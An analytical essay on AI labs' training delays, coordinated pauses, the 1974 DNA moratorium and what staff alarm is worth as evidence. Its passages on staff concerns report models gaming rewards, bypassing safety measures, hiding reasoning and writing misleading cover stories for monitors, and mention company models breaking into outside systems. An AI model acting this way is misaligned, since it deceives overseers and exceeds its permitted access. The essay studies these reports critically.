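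Tech Trenches also claims that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The blog quotes the October 26 version, in which Anthropic listed among its business risks a recent decision to put off pretraining its next base model by over a month to better protect the weights against theft. The claim is very probably right. The quoted passage matches the November essay on what was delayed, roughly how long and the security reason, and a company that planned to start in November would have had to decide at about that time. The essay added the dates and gave alignment as a second reason.

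So the delay had begun five weeks before it made headlines. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as leadership on safety. Yet the prospectus is the best outside evidence that the delay was real, because a company takes a legal risk if it makes false statements in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But the prospectus doesn't confirm the original date or show whether Anthropic would have been ready to start then.

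A proposal by annawang could make future delays easier to verify. For each new version of a model, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Any change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint, so the auditor could establish when a version existed without seeing it. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. She suggests starting at 10 days and possibly increasing to 90.

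The fingerprint can't show whether anyone used the model too early, so the auditor would also need records of what the company's computers were running. A developer might also fail to register a version that it wanted to use immediately. She proposes penalties for companies that wrongly claim a model isn't powerful enough to fall under the rule. None of this requires new science, and Anthropic already has outside evaluators on site, though thezvi thinks they have less access than employees.

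### Who decides when Anthropic is ready

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough, just as OpenAI decided when to restart its training. Anthropic has published no test that the new model's safeguards must pass, so it could declare success whenever waiting becomes too expensive.

Amodei has made much the same point. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that Anthropic's staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in its long safety reports. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he argued in 2025 that companies might become less willing to disclose such information as their models grew more powerful, so the law might have to require it. In the November essay, he writes that nobody should treat self-regulation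 by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Tech Trenches says this last remark describes the 14-day rule perfectly. It does, but that doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite. Someone who wants a law can reasonably follow it before it passes, and if the practice works, the law becomes easier to pass. But he can't reasonably ask people to trust the voluntary version in the meantime. Anthropic could reduce the problem now by publishing its requirements for January and letting its outside evaluators report whether it met them.

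### Products, profits and rivals

Anthropic kept releasing new products while it talked about slowing down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches concludes that everything that mattered for sales arrived on time, and that the only delay was to a training run outsiders could not see.

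One reply is that postponing the training run does more against the danger of self-improvement than holding back products would. Besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as describing "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches. Reassigning staff was a further sacrifice. But the criticism is right about scale, since six weeks is modest compared with the delay of Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the Mythos delay had probably lost Anthropic a large part of its lead of several months.

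Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, WPXI reports. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because the prospectus had already told them of it and other events that day may also have affected the price. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes, which obliges some funds to buy them. Mynavi News reports that investors seized on a passage about how quickly Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which drove down the shares of several software companies. If investors did welcome the delay, it may have been less of a sacrifice than Amodei suggested, but it was no less useful for that, since other companies would need less persuading if safety were profitable.

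Another complaint is that Anthropic wants rules that only rich companies can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says in the Freedom Bunker report that the established laboratories would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

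The rules that Anthropic proposed in June would exempt most companies, including start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they apply only to developers that use a very large amount of computing to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A well-funded challenger might meet those thresholds, and the cost of audits and evaluators would be a heavier burden for it than for Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion. The waiting period, by contrast, falls mainly on companies that advance the frontier and gives those behind them time to catch up.

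Le Pogam's remark about officials leaves out Amodei's June essay, in which he proposed limiting the government's power to block models to four kinds of danger, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The worry is still reasonable, because he didn't explain how that protection would work, and an agency that can extend a waiting period could do so to punish a company it dislikes. But the worry is an argument for courts and clear procedures more than for leaving the decision to the companies.

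### Does a duty that depends on rivals count as a duty?

Besides the promise that now depends on having a lead, Anthropic committed in June 2026 to slow down if its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches says Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because one of those rivals will never slow down.

A duty can depend on what other people do and still be a duty. If two farmers need a flood wall along both their fields, each has a duty to build their half if the other builds too, but not otherwise, because half a wall won't hold back the river. But some duties hold whatever other people do. A factory owner may not poison the river even if the factory upstream does, because he would be harming people himself.

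Developing a dangerous AI system is more like the factory. The developer exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and they still haven't agreed to it if a rival does the same. Rivals still matter, because they affect whether stopping makes anyone safer. Their presence could justify continuing if that reduced the total risk, as in the example where it fell from 20% to 15%. It couldn't justify skipping a precaution that would barely reduce the company's lead. So some of a developer's duties never depend on its rivals, such as securing its models and keeping its agents out of other people's computers. The duty to accept a long delay more plausibly does depend on them, because the delay might let a worse developer take the lead.

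Even then, the condition should be only that enough rivals slow down for the delay to lower the total risk. If every rival had to comply, a single holdout would free all the others from their commitments, even if its system were years behind.

Anyone who makes a conditional promise also takes on an immediate duty to help bring the condition about. A man who promises to stop drinking when his friends do, but keeps buying them drinks, isn't serious about his promise. Anthropic has done some of what this duty requires by letting evaluators in, announcing its delay and calling for a law that would bind its competitors as well as itself.

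But Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The November essay goes much further, calling for power to block training as well as release, and for states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Tech Trenches considers the draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants. Amodei may have come to want stricter rules in the following weeks, and promoting a bill that contains them would show it.

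### Delaying before anything goes wrong

OpenAI had several reasons to pause after July that had nothing to do with ethics. It had to repair its systems, calm its customers and avoid provoking regulators. If Anthropic delayed its training without an incident, fewer of these reasons applied, so its delay is better evidence that the company accepts some duty to be careful. However, Anthropic was selling shares that autumn, and a reputation for caution may have been useful. It also had some prompting, since its own models had broken into three organisations and Amodei had told every developer to treat the Hugging Face incident as its own.

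The company's motives matter less to the people at risk than how much the delay protects them. A precautionary delay can help even if the first serious failure would leave no chance to learn from it, but the developer doesn't know in advance what needs fixing, so it may spend the time on the wrong problems. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its internal systems. That suggests the time wasn't wasted, though the number doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were, and most of the work seems to have concerned theft and monitoring. Progress on alignment is harder to count, and Anthropic has not reported a comparable result there.

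A precautionary delay is also easier to abandon than one that follows an incident. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet, the company had to close a known gap before it could plausibly resume. Anthropic has no known gap to close, so under commercial pressure it could convince itself that its safeguards are good enough. The decision in January will therefore be a harder test than the one in the autumn. If the alignment work isn't finished, Anthropic will have to give up more of its lead to a rival that has just released four models.

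## The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium and the 2026 calls for a shared slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone, and both warn that a company that pauses alone for long will fall behind its rivals. Biologists avoided this problem in 1974, when laboratories in many countries agreed to postpone the same experiments.

Researchers had just learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They put this combined, or recombinant, DNA into the bacterium E. coli, which copied it as it multiplied. Some strains of E. coli live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. A bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might therefore escape and spread. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned an experiment of roughly this kind but postponed it after colleagues objected.

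### The letter and the conference

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other work with animal DNA could go on, with care. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked for a federal advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year.

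The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method, so the people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science. The nearest precedent cited in Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

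About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They replaced the halt with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued federal guidelines based on this idea in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory, from ordinary ones with careful working practices to ones with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria. In one common grade of these bacteria, no more than one in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory. The NIH still banned a few experiments altogether.

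Researchers then tested the danger directly. One team put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the decade and had exempted most experiments from them by the early 1980s.

### Was the halt needless?

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon regretted it. At Asilomar he wanted to lift the moratorium. He later said there was no evidence of danger and the rules had held up research on tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, he was right about the danger, since nobody has traced a cancer or an outbreak to the kinds of experiment Berg and his colleagues deferred.

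The halt lasted only seven months and covered two types of experiment. The first drug made with the method, human insulin, reached patients in 1982, and diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so the halt probably caused very few deaths, if any. The rules that followed were more of a burden. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to Porton Down, a British centre for research on germ warfare, because the American guidelines required a top-level laboratory for its work on human insulin. The biotechnology company Genentech produced human insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which came under looser rules.

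Berg defended the decision in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, arguing mainly that it had won the public's trust and so let the research go ahead. The evidence for this is mixed. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and the scientists' own warnings had helped cause the alarm. But a panel of residents then studied the question and recommended that the work continue with a few extra safeguards. The panel's recommendation comes closer to the consent of the people at risk than anything AI developers have obtained.

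Watson's complaint doesn't show that the biologists were wrong to call the halt in 1974, just as the safe outcome at Trinity doesn't settle whether the physicists had checked enough. The biologists had hardly any data then, and a short delay was a way to get some without holding up research much. His complaint is stronger against the rules that stayed in force for years after the evidence was reassuring.

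### The unilateralist's curse

If even one laboratory had done the experiments, the restraint of all the others would have achieved much less. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why one laboratory is likely to go ahead even if everyone means well. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

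Suppose that a step would do one unit of harm, so its true value is −1. Five teams estimate the value independently. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit and are as likely to be too high as too low. A team wrongly favours the step if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42%. So the chance that at least one goes ahead is

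1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

With 20 teams it would be 97%. No team in this example is reckless or greedy, and the typical estimate is exactly right.

The unilateralist's curse may have affected nuclear research as early as 1939. Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos, realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. Other physicists may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project, according to Bostrom et al.

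Their simplest remedy is for the teams to share their evidence before anyone acts. This may bring the teams' estimates closer together, but people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share.

Teams that can't talk to each other can still require a higher estimate before they act. A team whose estimate is decisive should assume that all the others reached lower ones, and so trust its own less. In the philosophers' model, four teams do best if each acts only when its estimate is above +1, instead of above zero. If the five teams in the example all used that threshold, the chance of a harmful launch would fall from 58% to 11%.

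They can also leave the decision to a law, an existing institution or a vote. With a majority vote, three of the five teams would have to make the same mistake, which happens only 3% of the time. A team that can't arrange a vote could try to guess how one would go. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 moratorium as an example of this kind of deference, since the biologists agreed to wait until they had settled the safety questions together.

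One objection to deferring is that progress often depends on people who don't. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. The five-team example can also be reversed. If a step would do one unit of good and any one of the teams could veto it, they would block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out right better than the ones who did damage, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Deferring to others makes things worse in a group that is already too timid, as they concede, but AI companies don't look like such a group.

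The arithmetic also assumes that the teams' errors are independent, though AI companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If all five teams made the same error, the chance of a harmful step would be 16%, as with one team. But they may also share a bias, because all of them profit from going ahead. If that bias raises every estimate by one unit, each team is wrong half the time, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong half the time. Voting cancels out individual mistakes but not a shared bias, so people who don't profit from the project should have a say in the decision.

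### Rivals who agree and still can't stop

The curse concerns people who disagree about whether a step is harmful. AI companies are partly in a different position, which *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whether or not the other slows down. Sharing evidence won't help them, because they already agree. Each needs a way to verify that the other has slowed down.

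AI has both problems, and it is often hard to tell which one explains a company's decision. A chief executive who says that rivals leave no choice may also be more optimistic about the technology than most people. An agreement between companies would relieve the pressure from rivals, but it wouldn't correct the executives' optimism.

### From the 2023 open letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company a few months later. The companies didn't stop, and Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Unlike the signatories of 1974, who paused their own research, most of those who signed the 2023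 letter were asking others to stop.

Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a more limited scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would all resume only once they had suitable precautions. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise this: public pressure on companies, a formal agreement, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. They warned that an agreement might break competition law, which can treat a promise between rivals to hold back products as a cartel.

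Companies took up only part of the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and none promised to stop because of a failure elsewhere. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, no agreement obliged its rivals to do the same.

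A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford said that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

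The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints one count, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years, thought the statement far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Thezvi agrees that the wording is vague, but thinks a blunter text would have had fewer signatures. He is probably right, and people who disagree about the danger can still support building the tools. But the vague wording also means that nobody who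 signed has promised to do anything. Berg and his colleagues named the experiments they were putting off, so other scientists could have noticed if they had gone ahead with them.

### Limits based on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed something closer to a list of forbidden experiments. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

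A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score each prediction by taking the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next and reversing the sign. The average score over the whole text is the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. For example, if a model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 50% and 25%, the scores using natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.8, which means the predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a guess between 2.8 equally likely options.

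OpenAI's log-perplexity on its main test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki associates the latest part of this seemingly small gain with new, advanced skills in hacking and mathematics. He expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants.

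Perplexity has some advantages over computing power as the basis for a limit. If a company's methods improve, it can train a model with better perplexity on the same computers, which a limit on computing power wouldn't prevent. Developers can also measure perplexity at the end of pretraining, long before a release.

Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it leaves out everything a model gains later. Learning to reason step by step, for example, greatly increases a model's abilities but doesn't lower its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) shows this with OpenAI's own figures, which barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of the progress between those models. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists this weakness too and wants other measurements used alongside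 perplexity.

Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI's test uses its own internal code, and other developers have different data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. These problems look easier to fix than the first. An independent body could keep a secret collection of varied texts, run every company's model on it and calculate the score per character instead of per token. The companies would have to give it access to models they now guard closely.

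Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it would apply. He also hasn't settled the milestone for going past it, although he gives one example, a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has settled who would verify any of this. So far, the proposal resembles the Berg letter without its two named types of experiment. But OpenAI has at least given something up, because publishing its figures told competitors where it stood. Thezvi has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

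### What made it easier in 1974

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and only a handful of companies can train a frontier model today. Breaches would be easier to detect in AI, because training one requires data centres so large that inspectors could hardly overlook them, whereas a biologist could have broken the moratorium with a bench and a few test tubes.

The biologists could also describe the dangerous experiments in two paragraphs. AI developers can't yet do this, because a training run that produces a dangerous model may look much like one that produces a harmless model. They could try to define the dangerous work by setting a limit on perplexity, or by banning the use of new models to build their successors. The ban is more clearly connected to the danger people worry about, but it would be harder to check.

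Most recombinant DNA research was publicly funded, so the NIH could refuse grants to anyone who ignored the rules. The leading AI companies raise their own money and have little need of grants, so governments would have to enforce a slowdown by other means, such as licences or control over the supply of chips.

There was also little profit at stake at first, but Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA before the NIH had certified it. In his 2008 essay, Berg warned that scientists must act early because it will be too late once corporate researchers dominate a field. Corporate researchers have dominated AI for years.

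Even the universal moratorium did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up a secret programme in the same years to use the new genetics in weapons. A voluntary agreement among scientists who published their work could neither detect nor stop such a programme. A joint halt in AI would have the same problem with secret government projects, so it would need inspections like those countries use to control nuclear weapons. It might not need every country at first. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough.

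One of the four conditions still holds, one holds in part, and the two about money no longer hold. A voluntary halt like the one in 1974 is therefore unlikely to last if it costs the companies much. Companies are more likely to keep to a short halt, or to one that governments enforce.

### A duty to seek a joint halt

If developers mean it when they say they can't stop because of their rivals, they have a strong reason to seek a joint halt, which would solve that problem. In the earlier example of a careful company and a careless rival, the risk of catastrophe was 15% if both raced and 5% if they paused together. Even if a serious effort to arrange a joint pause had only a 10% chance of success, it would lower the expected risk from 15% to 14%, which is equivalent to preventing 80 million expected deaths. The company keeps its whole lead while it negotiates, so fear of falling behind is no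 reason not to try.

A developer that honestly believes a joint halt would do more harm than good has no duty to seek one, but it also can't use its rivals as an excuse for continuing.

A company could easily meet this duty in name only, by calling for a joint halt every few months, expecting nobody to agree, and carrying on. To be taken seriously, it should state the terms it would accept: which work would stop, how many rivals would have to join, who would check, and what evidence would end the halt. It should also publish the measurements that such an agreement would need and ask governments to make the agreement legal. It shouldn't insist that every rival sign first, because then the company least worried about AI would decide for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, since any one member can block it.

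Berg's committee deferred its own experiments while it asked other scientists to do the same. If an AI company's rivals really are more dangerous, it can't safely copy this with an open-ended halt. But it could delay one specific step for a fixed period, publish the conditions for extending the delay, and give its rivals that long to respond.

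## Staff alarm at OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026: what developers' anxiety is worth as a reason

Accidents, test results and fear of theft led to the delays described so far. In the autumn of 2026 there was another possible reason for delay: some of the people who build these models had become afraid of them. Their fear might be a warning that the companies should act on, or it might be an understandable reaction to stressful work and little evidence about the models.

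### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The November 24 report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the companies could solve the problem, but others doubted it and wanted them to stop training new models entirely.

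Part of the complaint was technical. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating for a higher score, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. The sources also said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees also felt that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and might choose profits over safety.

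An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited the pretraining delay, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that last remark. Business Today describes a compromise in which outsiders would get the models' abilities only through products for business, science and mathematics, and the remark counts against it.

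### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, had already raised the alarm under his own name. On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. He later told the BBC that staff still at the companies were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

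Two of his former colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) prints both posts.

But Coxon and Hubinger were worried about the future, and neither was reporting a fault in a particular model. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low and fears what recursive self-improvement could lead to. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon also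 said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would make people cut corners later. The November sources, by contrast, described things that existing models had done, which somebody could check.

### What an anonymous report leaves out

International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that Axios named none of the employees and printed no answer from executives to the charge about profits. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources worked at the companies, had used the models themselves, or wanted training to stop. A researcher who caught a model lying and someone who only heard about it each count as one source.

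People have good reasons to stay anonymous when their jobs and shares are at stake, and the reporter presumably knows who these employees are. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants the public to hear from them directly. Questioning them under oath would show what each had seen, though some would refuse to appear.

Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed such warnings from technology leaders as a way to advertise their products or win favourable rules. This may explain some of what executives say, but it is a poor explanation of anonymous complaints about those same executives. The timing of the November leak also makes marketing an unlikely motive, since Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning. Those who dismiss the fears can be self-interested too. Tom's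 Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* recounts that Jensen Huang, who calls the fears a distraction, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips.

### The suffering of worried staff

Developers' anxiety could matter to a decision about delay as evidence of danger, as a harm to the people who feel it, or as a distortion of their judgment. The harm is the easiest to assess, and some of it is real. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson quotes an engineer who, on days when the automation works well, "can't help but think nothing I do matters".

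If 10,000 employees each had a year so miserable that it was worth only half an ordinary one, together they would lose the equivalent of 5,000 years of life. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people, who have about 40 years left on average, means an expected loss of 3.2 billion years, or 640,000 times as much. Sparing the staff that year of misery would therefore be worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 64 million.

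Public anxiety adds up to more than developers' anxiety because the public is so much larger. If a billion people each lost 1% of a year's wellbeing to worrying about AI, the total would be 10 million years, equivalent to a rise of about 0.003 percentage points in the risk of extinction. That is a thirtieth of the 0.09 points by which a six-week delay has to reduce the risk, in the rough count based on Bostrom's figures.

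So a company shouldn't postpone a project to make its staff feel better. Like any employer, it owes them help, such as time off or a move to other work, but it can provide that without delaying the project. Easing their distress wouldn't address what they are worried about, though. Two months after he resigned, Coxon told AFP that he was more "scared about the state of the world" than upset about the turmoil in his own life, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

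### Counting the same danger twice

If an engineer is afraid because she thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster, the expected harm already includes the deaths that might follow, multiplied by 10%. Treating her fear as a further reason to stop counts the same danger twice. Her distress is the only additional harm, and it is tiny compared with the danger itself.

Managers can make a similar mistake with evidence. Suppose they put the chance that a model has a serious defect at 10%. A test then gives a result that is three times as likely if the defect exists as if it doesn't, which raises their estimate to 25%. The engineers read the result and become alarmed. If the managers treat the alarm as new evidence of the same strength, they will raise the estimate to 50%, although nobody has learned anything since the test. They should first ask why the engineers are alarmed, and keep the estimate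 at 25% if the reason is the test.

### When alarm is evidence

Alarm is informative if it occurs more often when something is wrong. Take the same 10% starting estimate, before any test, and suppose that staff would become alarmed 60% of the time if the model had a serious defect and 20% of the time if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

P(defect | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

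Out of 100 such models, 10 would have a defect, and 6 of these would cause alarm. Of the 90 sound ones, 18 would also cause alarm. Three in four alarms would therefore be false, but an alarm would still raise the estimated chance of a defect from 10% to 25%. If staff were calm, the estimate would fall to about 5%. If staff were equally likely to be alarmed whether or not a model had a defect, the estimate would stay at 10% however frightened they were.

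How much developers' alarm reveals about a model depends on how easily they are alarmed. Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI. If half its staff would be alarmed by a sound model and 60% by a defective one, an employee's alarm raises the probability that the model is defective only from 10% to about 12%. Coxon thinks that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. If only 3% of them would be alarmed by a sound model and 30% by a defective one, alarm from one of them would raise the probability from 10% to about 53%. Alarm from someone who is normally relaxed about AI may therefore deserve more attention than alarm from someone who has expected disaster for ten years.

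Marks's remark about senior staff is hard to interpret for the same reason. Senior people see more of the evidence, so their greater worry could mean the evidence points to danger. But the most worried people may have joined early, and early joiners tend to become senior.

Alarm is most useful when people can say what caused it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for a delay. They pointed out that rubber seals in the boosters had let hot gas past on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, and that the next morning would be much colder. Their managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven astronauts died. NASA could have examined the engineers' reason without having to weigh their feelings.

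### Two dozen sources are not two dozen signals

If two people became alarmed independently, and each alarm were three times as likely with a defect as without one, the estimated probability of a defect would rise from 10% to 50%. With five people it would be 96%, and with two dozen it would be practically certain that there was a defect. Reading the Axios report this way can't be right.

Colleagues read the same test results and hear about each other's worries. If five engineers are reacting to one disturbing transcript, their alarm is about as much evidence as one engineer's, and the estimate stays at 25%. A sixth engineer who found something odd in different records would add more evidence than fifty others who had heard about the transcript. Outside experts aren't fully independent either. Paul Christiano, who warned in September of a "meaningful risk" that AI slips irreversibly out of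 control in the very near term, had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and once worked for the company.

Reporters also look for worried people. On the figures above, 200 employees in a company of 1,000 would be alarmed even if the model were sound, and 600 if it were defective. A persistent reporter could find 25 alarmed employees in either case, so the number of sources doesn't help to tell the two cases apart, but an anonymous poll of the whole staff would. The July letter came closer to a poll, but its demands were so modest that employees who weren't alarmed could sign it.

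The sources' statements about hidden reasoning are better evidence than the number of sources. They also fit OpenAI's admission, two months earlier, that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than the model before it. A company that wants to learn from its staff should ask each person privately, before any meeting, what they have seen and how worried they are. After a meeting, they will have influenced one another, and nobody can tell what each would have said independently.

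### What fear does to estimates of risk

Psychologists call anxiety integral if the matter being decided causes it, and incidental if people carry it over from something else, such as a sick child or a bad night's sleep. Only integral anxiety can be evidence about an AI model, but people can't always tell which kind they have.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner published four studies of fear and anger in 2001. Three of them compared people who were generally fearful with people who were generally angry. In one, participants imagined a disease that threatened 600 people and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Fearful people tended to prefer the certain result, and angry people the gamble. In the last study, the researchers asked participants to write about what made them most afraid or most angry, then to estimate their chances of various good and bad events later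 in life. Those who wrote about fear were more pessimistic than those who wrote about anger. Participants had learned nothing new about their prospects from the writing, so an emotion unrelated to the estimates had distorted their judgment.

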